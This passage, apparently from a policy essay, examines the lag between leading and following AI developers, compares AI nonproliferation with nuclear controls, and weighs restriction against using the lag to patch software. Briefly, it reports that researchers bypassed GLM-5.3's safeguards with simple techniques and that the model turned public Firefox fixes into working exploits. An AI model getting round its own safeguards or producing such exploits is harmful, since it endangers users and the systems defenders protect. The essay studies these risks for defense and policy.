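Gan chose the values and costs to illustrate the argument, so the dates aren't forecasts. The game also assumes that being ahead even briefly is worth a great deal. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the final milestone first. The finding that warning time shrinks is more robust, because it depends only on compute continuing to grow. It also suggests limiting new chips as well as new models, a remedy that Gan's game leaves out.

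### How well anyone knows *d*

In the simplified model, halving *d* eventually doubles the lag. In Gan's fuller model, halving it at the moment a leader stops adds only 2.9 months to the 12-month catch-up time, because the starting gap has had no time to widen. By comparison, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. The length of an agreement depends more on compute growth and the cost of inspection than on *d*.

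Nobody has measured *d* directly. Gan's figure of 10.6% a month is the value that makes the model reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and both of those targets are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The group's own range for the lag allows very different values, even if the catch-up time is exactly a year. With constant speeds, the calculation gives:

| Lag | *d*, per month | Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader |
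|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24% | 94% |
| 6 months | 13% | 80% |
| 8 months | 7% | 58% |

The 13% for a six-month lag differs from Gan's 10.6% because Gan's model lets research speed up over time.

Evidence on compute suggests that the fitted model underestimates what followers can do alone. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the model's follower does only as much research as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Parrack puts China's compute at about a ninth of America's, which would let China work at about a third of the leader's speed (√(1/9)). In Gan's table, followers near that speed catch up in roughly eight to nine months instead of 12. If Chinese companies also use compute more efficiently than American companies do, they would catch up even sooner. A planner who counts on a full year after a halt is therefore probably too optimistic.

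The distillation defenses and chip rule of late 2026 may eventually allow a better estimate, but under the follower equation their effects would appear slowly. If the defenses halved *d* from 0.1 to 0.05, the lag in the starting case would rise from six months to only 8.7 after a year, before eventually reaching 12 months. Published estimates of the lag already differ by more than this 2.7-month increase, and the loss of foreign chips would lower *b* at the same time.

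## Nonproliferation when the lag is months

Nonproliferation means stopping a dangerous technology from spreading to more countries or groups. Governments have tried it with nuclear weapons since 1945, and people who want to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities often use nuclear policy as a template. Much of the science behind the bomb was public from the start, yet other countries took years to build one.

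### How long the first nuclear followers took

Physicists described nuclear fission in ordinary journals in 1939. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, a history of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic bombs. In it, the physicist Henry Smyth explained the basic science and how the Americans had organized the work, but left out most of the engineering. Foreign readers could learn from it which broad approaches had succeeded.

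| Country | First test | Years after the first US test (July 1945) | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | Spies in the Manhattan Project |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7.2 | British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | Some scientists had worked on the wartime project in Canada |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | Soviet advisers and equipment until about 1960 |

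Some of the delay was by choice, since Britain did not decide to build a bomb until January 1947 and China until 1955. Even after deciding, Britain took almost six years and China almost ten. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash program in August 1945. The Manhattan Project had taken about three, with far more money but without knowing whether a bomb would work.

The Soviet Union had the best information of any follower. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed account of the American bomb design, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test. Historians usually estimate that spying saved them one or two years. Most of the remaining time went to finding uranium and building the plants to turn it into bomb material.

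The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that tacit knowledge also held followers back. From interviews with weapons designers, they concluded that the work depended on judgment that people acquired through practice and could not fully write down. Each new program therefore had to reinvent part of the technology, even with documents or spies to help. They argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if designers retired without training successors.

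Their summary for The Independent shows how badly some of the best physicists underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected to be hard.

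An American government experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to try to build a nuclear bomb. It asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design one from public information. They finished in 1967 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts judged the design credible.

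The experiment is good evidence that competent outsiders could recover the design knowledge, but the physicists did not have to build anything. Few of the things a country needs to build a bomb can be copied from a document. Besides the will to build one, the requirements listed in Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* include enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a huge construction project.

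### Why governments controlled materials

Secrecy could do little more than delay a determined country if three new graduates could work out a design in a library. Materials were easier to control because the plants that produce them are large, expensive and hard to hide, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out.

Controls still took a long time to set up. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal in 1946 to put nuclear materials under international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. India made the material for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries then formed a group to coordinate their rules.

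In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Controls on materials helped, but so did alliances that made a bomb seem unnecessary, and many countries did not want one.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says the policy also took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that control was at least somewhat enforceable because every weapon depended on a physical bottleneck.

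### How well the comparison fits AI

| | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A copied design still leaves the follower to make the material for each bomb | A copied model is the finished product |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Civilian use | A few hundred power plants, plus research and medicine | Ordinary work in almost every industry, often with the same model an attacker would use |
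| Inspection | Inspectors can measure and seal materials | Inspectors could count chips in large data centers, but not copies of a model on private computers |
| Recall | Governments can remove material and dismantle weapons | Nobody can recall published weights |

The comparison works best for training frontier models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a few manufacturers make the chips and that satellites can spot large data centers. It also cites a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard tests.

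Nonproliferation works much less well for preventing a particular dangerous use, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* compares this to a world where bombs needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few big plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

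Suppose a bomb needed a plant's entire annual output, and that amount then fell by a factor of three each year, the illustrative rate used for AI algorithms. After five years, a bomb would need about a day and a half of output (365 / 3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.5).

Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A terrorist group that wants a capability frontier models had a year ago may therefore not need a data center. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that inspections modeled on nuclear safeguards are no longer sufficient, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on local hardware.

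Nuclear policy also had more time. The IAEA opened 12 years after the first nuclear test, a period 24 times as long as a six-month lag. An AI agreement that took 12 years to negotiate would come far too late for the models that prompted it.

### Keeping dangerous skills from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat major powers and "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, differently. They expect the United States and China to deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the aim there is to limit what they can do. The plan has three layers:

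1. **Chips.** Governments would "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Sellers would need a license naming the buyer, owners would report resales, and officials would visit data centers. Chips could also check their own location and shut down in the wrong country.
2. **Weights and research.** Companies would protect these from terrorists and from their own staff, some of whom may want to release them on principle. Countries would agree never to release the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.
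3. **Use.** Developers would filter dangerous requests, verify customers who need sensitive help and let governments test the safeguards. Developers would also be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think companies can keep secrets from a superpower. Trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese citizens who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about published weights, which reach everyone, including terrorists.

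The plan therefore depends on persuading China. The plan's proponents argue that Washington worked with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-interest, and that no government wants terrorists to have these models.

Recent experience with the third layer is discouraging. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that failed against Claude to bypass the safeguards of Zhipu AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for a competitor of Zhipu, but AISI also says of open-weight models in general that users can remove their training to refuse harmful requests, and that developers can no longer monitor or ban anyone.

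### Using the lag to prepare

Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but she objects to making preventing access the main goal, especially for longer than a couple of years. She separates policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a beginner attack a power grid. She expects controls on a fixed level to become more invasive and less effective.

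She calls the lag an "adaptation buffer". When a frontier model gains a dangerous skill, society learns what attackers will soon be able to do and has limited time to prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery. For biological threats, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She presents these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

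Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued for reducing the harm expected from a given spread of AI, because limiting the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and it also blocks good uses.

Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests. She supports limited measures that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and say it gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, though Toner reads their paper as a plan to restrict access indefinitely. The two sides still disagree about whether tracking chips is a worthwhile defense against terrorists. Toner thinks it is hopeless against someone with eight chips in a basement but useful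 for limiting who can train frontier models.

She also warns that preparation might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. She doesn't apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control.

### Measuring what Chinese models can do

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thinks the lag gets too much attention. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3 to 12 months over the previous two years. He argues that a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack unaided threatens the United States even if an American model is better. Policymakers can become complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, but the size of the lead doesn't show which dangerous abilities Chinese models have gained.

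Remler makes six recommendations. Most of them would give governments better information:

- The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours of release, with $10–20 million a year for its testing center, CAISI.
- CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would issue warnings about Chinese models and set up a center where companies could share intelligence on threats.
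- The government would write security testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models.
- National laboratories would test military and biological abilities in secret.
- A small group of allies would meet monthly and disband if it achieved nothing measurable in a year.
- The Commerce Department would report on China's AI industry twice a year.

Remler complained that Commerce had published only three such assessments, each weeks or months late. Commerce was still well short of his target in September, when CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 nearly four weeks after analysts had begun discussing the model. That delay is about a sixth of a six-month lag. Remler also criticized Britain's AISI for never having mentioned a Chinese model, but it published tests of two the following month.

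Remler recognizes that better information would not stop anyone from downloading a model. In an August 2026 article for CNAS, he rejected both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and called for direct action to weaken the companies that make them.

### The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction argue that it mostly takes tools away from defenders. AISI warns about the dangers of open weights but also lists their benefits. An organization can run an open-weight model without sending private data to the developer, adapt it to its own systems and rely on it not to change. Some safety research is impossible without access to the weights.

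Open-weight models are also cheaper. A long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. Lower prices would help small companies check their own networks, but they would also help attackers.

Restricting strong models to selected customers creates another inequality. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with about 50 partners through a program called Project Glasswing, so most defenders had to prepare without it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

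Others object to the nuclear comparison itself. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises false hopes and distracts from rules for particular sectors. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that AI security will look more like fraud prevention, where companies assume that criminals have good tools and focus on protecting their own systems.

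This position has commercial supporters. Fedasiuk reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Nvidia gains when more people run AI models, because it sells many of the chips the models run on.

### What six months gives a software defender

Software is a good test of the adaptation argument, because defenders can use a frontier model to find flaws before attackers get an equally capable one. By May 22, 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Finding the flaws proved easier than dealing with them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, report and fix what AI finds.

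By the same date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to its public tally, quoted by Openwall (2026). The security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes five months into the project, or about 40 a month. A simple formula gives the share that defenders can fix before a follower catches up:

share fixed = fixes per month × lag in months / flaws reported

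At 40 fixes a month, the projects can fix about 15% of the 1,596 flaws during a six-month lag. Lengthening the lag to eight months raises the share to 20%, while doubling the pace of fixing over six months raises it to 30%. A policy that adds two months to the lag therefore helps these projects as much as fixing flaws one-third faster.

The 15% is only a rough guide, because Anthropic may not know of every fix and maintainers presumably start with the worst flaws. Some reports were also false alarms. For example, only one of five findings in the widely used program curl proved to be a real security flaw. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details.

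Well-staffed teams can do far better. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

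Mozilla's fixes can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, and a capable attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, tested this for Epoch AI with GLM-5.3. The model produced working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox, each in under two days. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, though Ament and colleagues warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed.

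Suppose a browser ships updates once a week, fixes become public at random times during the week, and attackers need two days. A fix that waits *W* days for the next update leaves users exposed for *W* − 2 days, or not at all if *W* is under 2. The average exposure is

(7 − 2)<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 7) ≈ 1.8 days per fix

Shipping an update every two days would bring the exposure to zero in this example if users installed updates immediately, but many don't. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test updates first and shut systems down to install them. Most attacks already use known flaws that somebody has not yet patched.

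Six months is therefore long enough for a well-funded developer to clear much of a backlog and learn to release fixes faster, but not for hundreds of small projects to fix everything an AI finds, or for every hospital and water company to change how it updates its machines. Firefox's experience suggests defenders should use the lag to speed up their procedures as well as to fix old bugs, because the danger from newly published fixes continues after followers catch up. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and getting them to users faster.

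### Which facts would favor each position

If dangerous skills stay expensive to reproduce, or defenses take years to build, restriction becomes more attractive. Biology may be such a case, since a new vaccine or a national stockpile takes longer than a software update. The strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues also needs Chinese cooperation, because China makes the best open-weight models. There are some signs of it:

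- Zhipu AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.
- China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Wire China (2026).
- American and Chinese experts have discussed working together against misuse by terrorists and criminals, as Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describes.

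But Zhipu did eventually publish the weights, and one developer that refuses to cooperate is enough to make a skill available to everyone.

Toner's approach looks better if defenders use each buffer to protect systems. Researchers could measure the share of serious flaws for which defenders release a fix and users install it before an open-weight model can exploit the flaw. If that share stays near 15% in most projects, governments would need to pay for more maintainers or find ways to lengthen the lag.

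The value of Remler's proposals depends on whether assessments change anyone's behavior. If companies stop using a model or tighten their security within days of a warning, a 72-hour deadline is worth the money. If they ignore warnings, the assessments would still help officials decide when to impose stronger measures.

The case against restriction would be stronger if successful attacks did not rise after releases like GLM-5.3, and if defenders without access to closed models used open-weight ones to find and fix many flaws. The release of GLM-5.3 offers a chance to test this, although a rise in attacks might also come from stolen accounts on closed services. To separate these causes, investigators would need to record which model attackers used, but they often can't tell when the model runs on a private computer.
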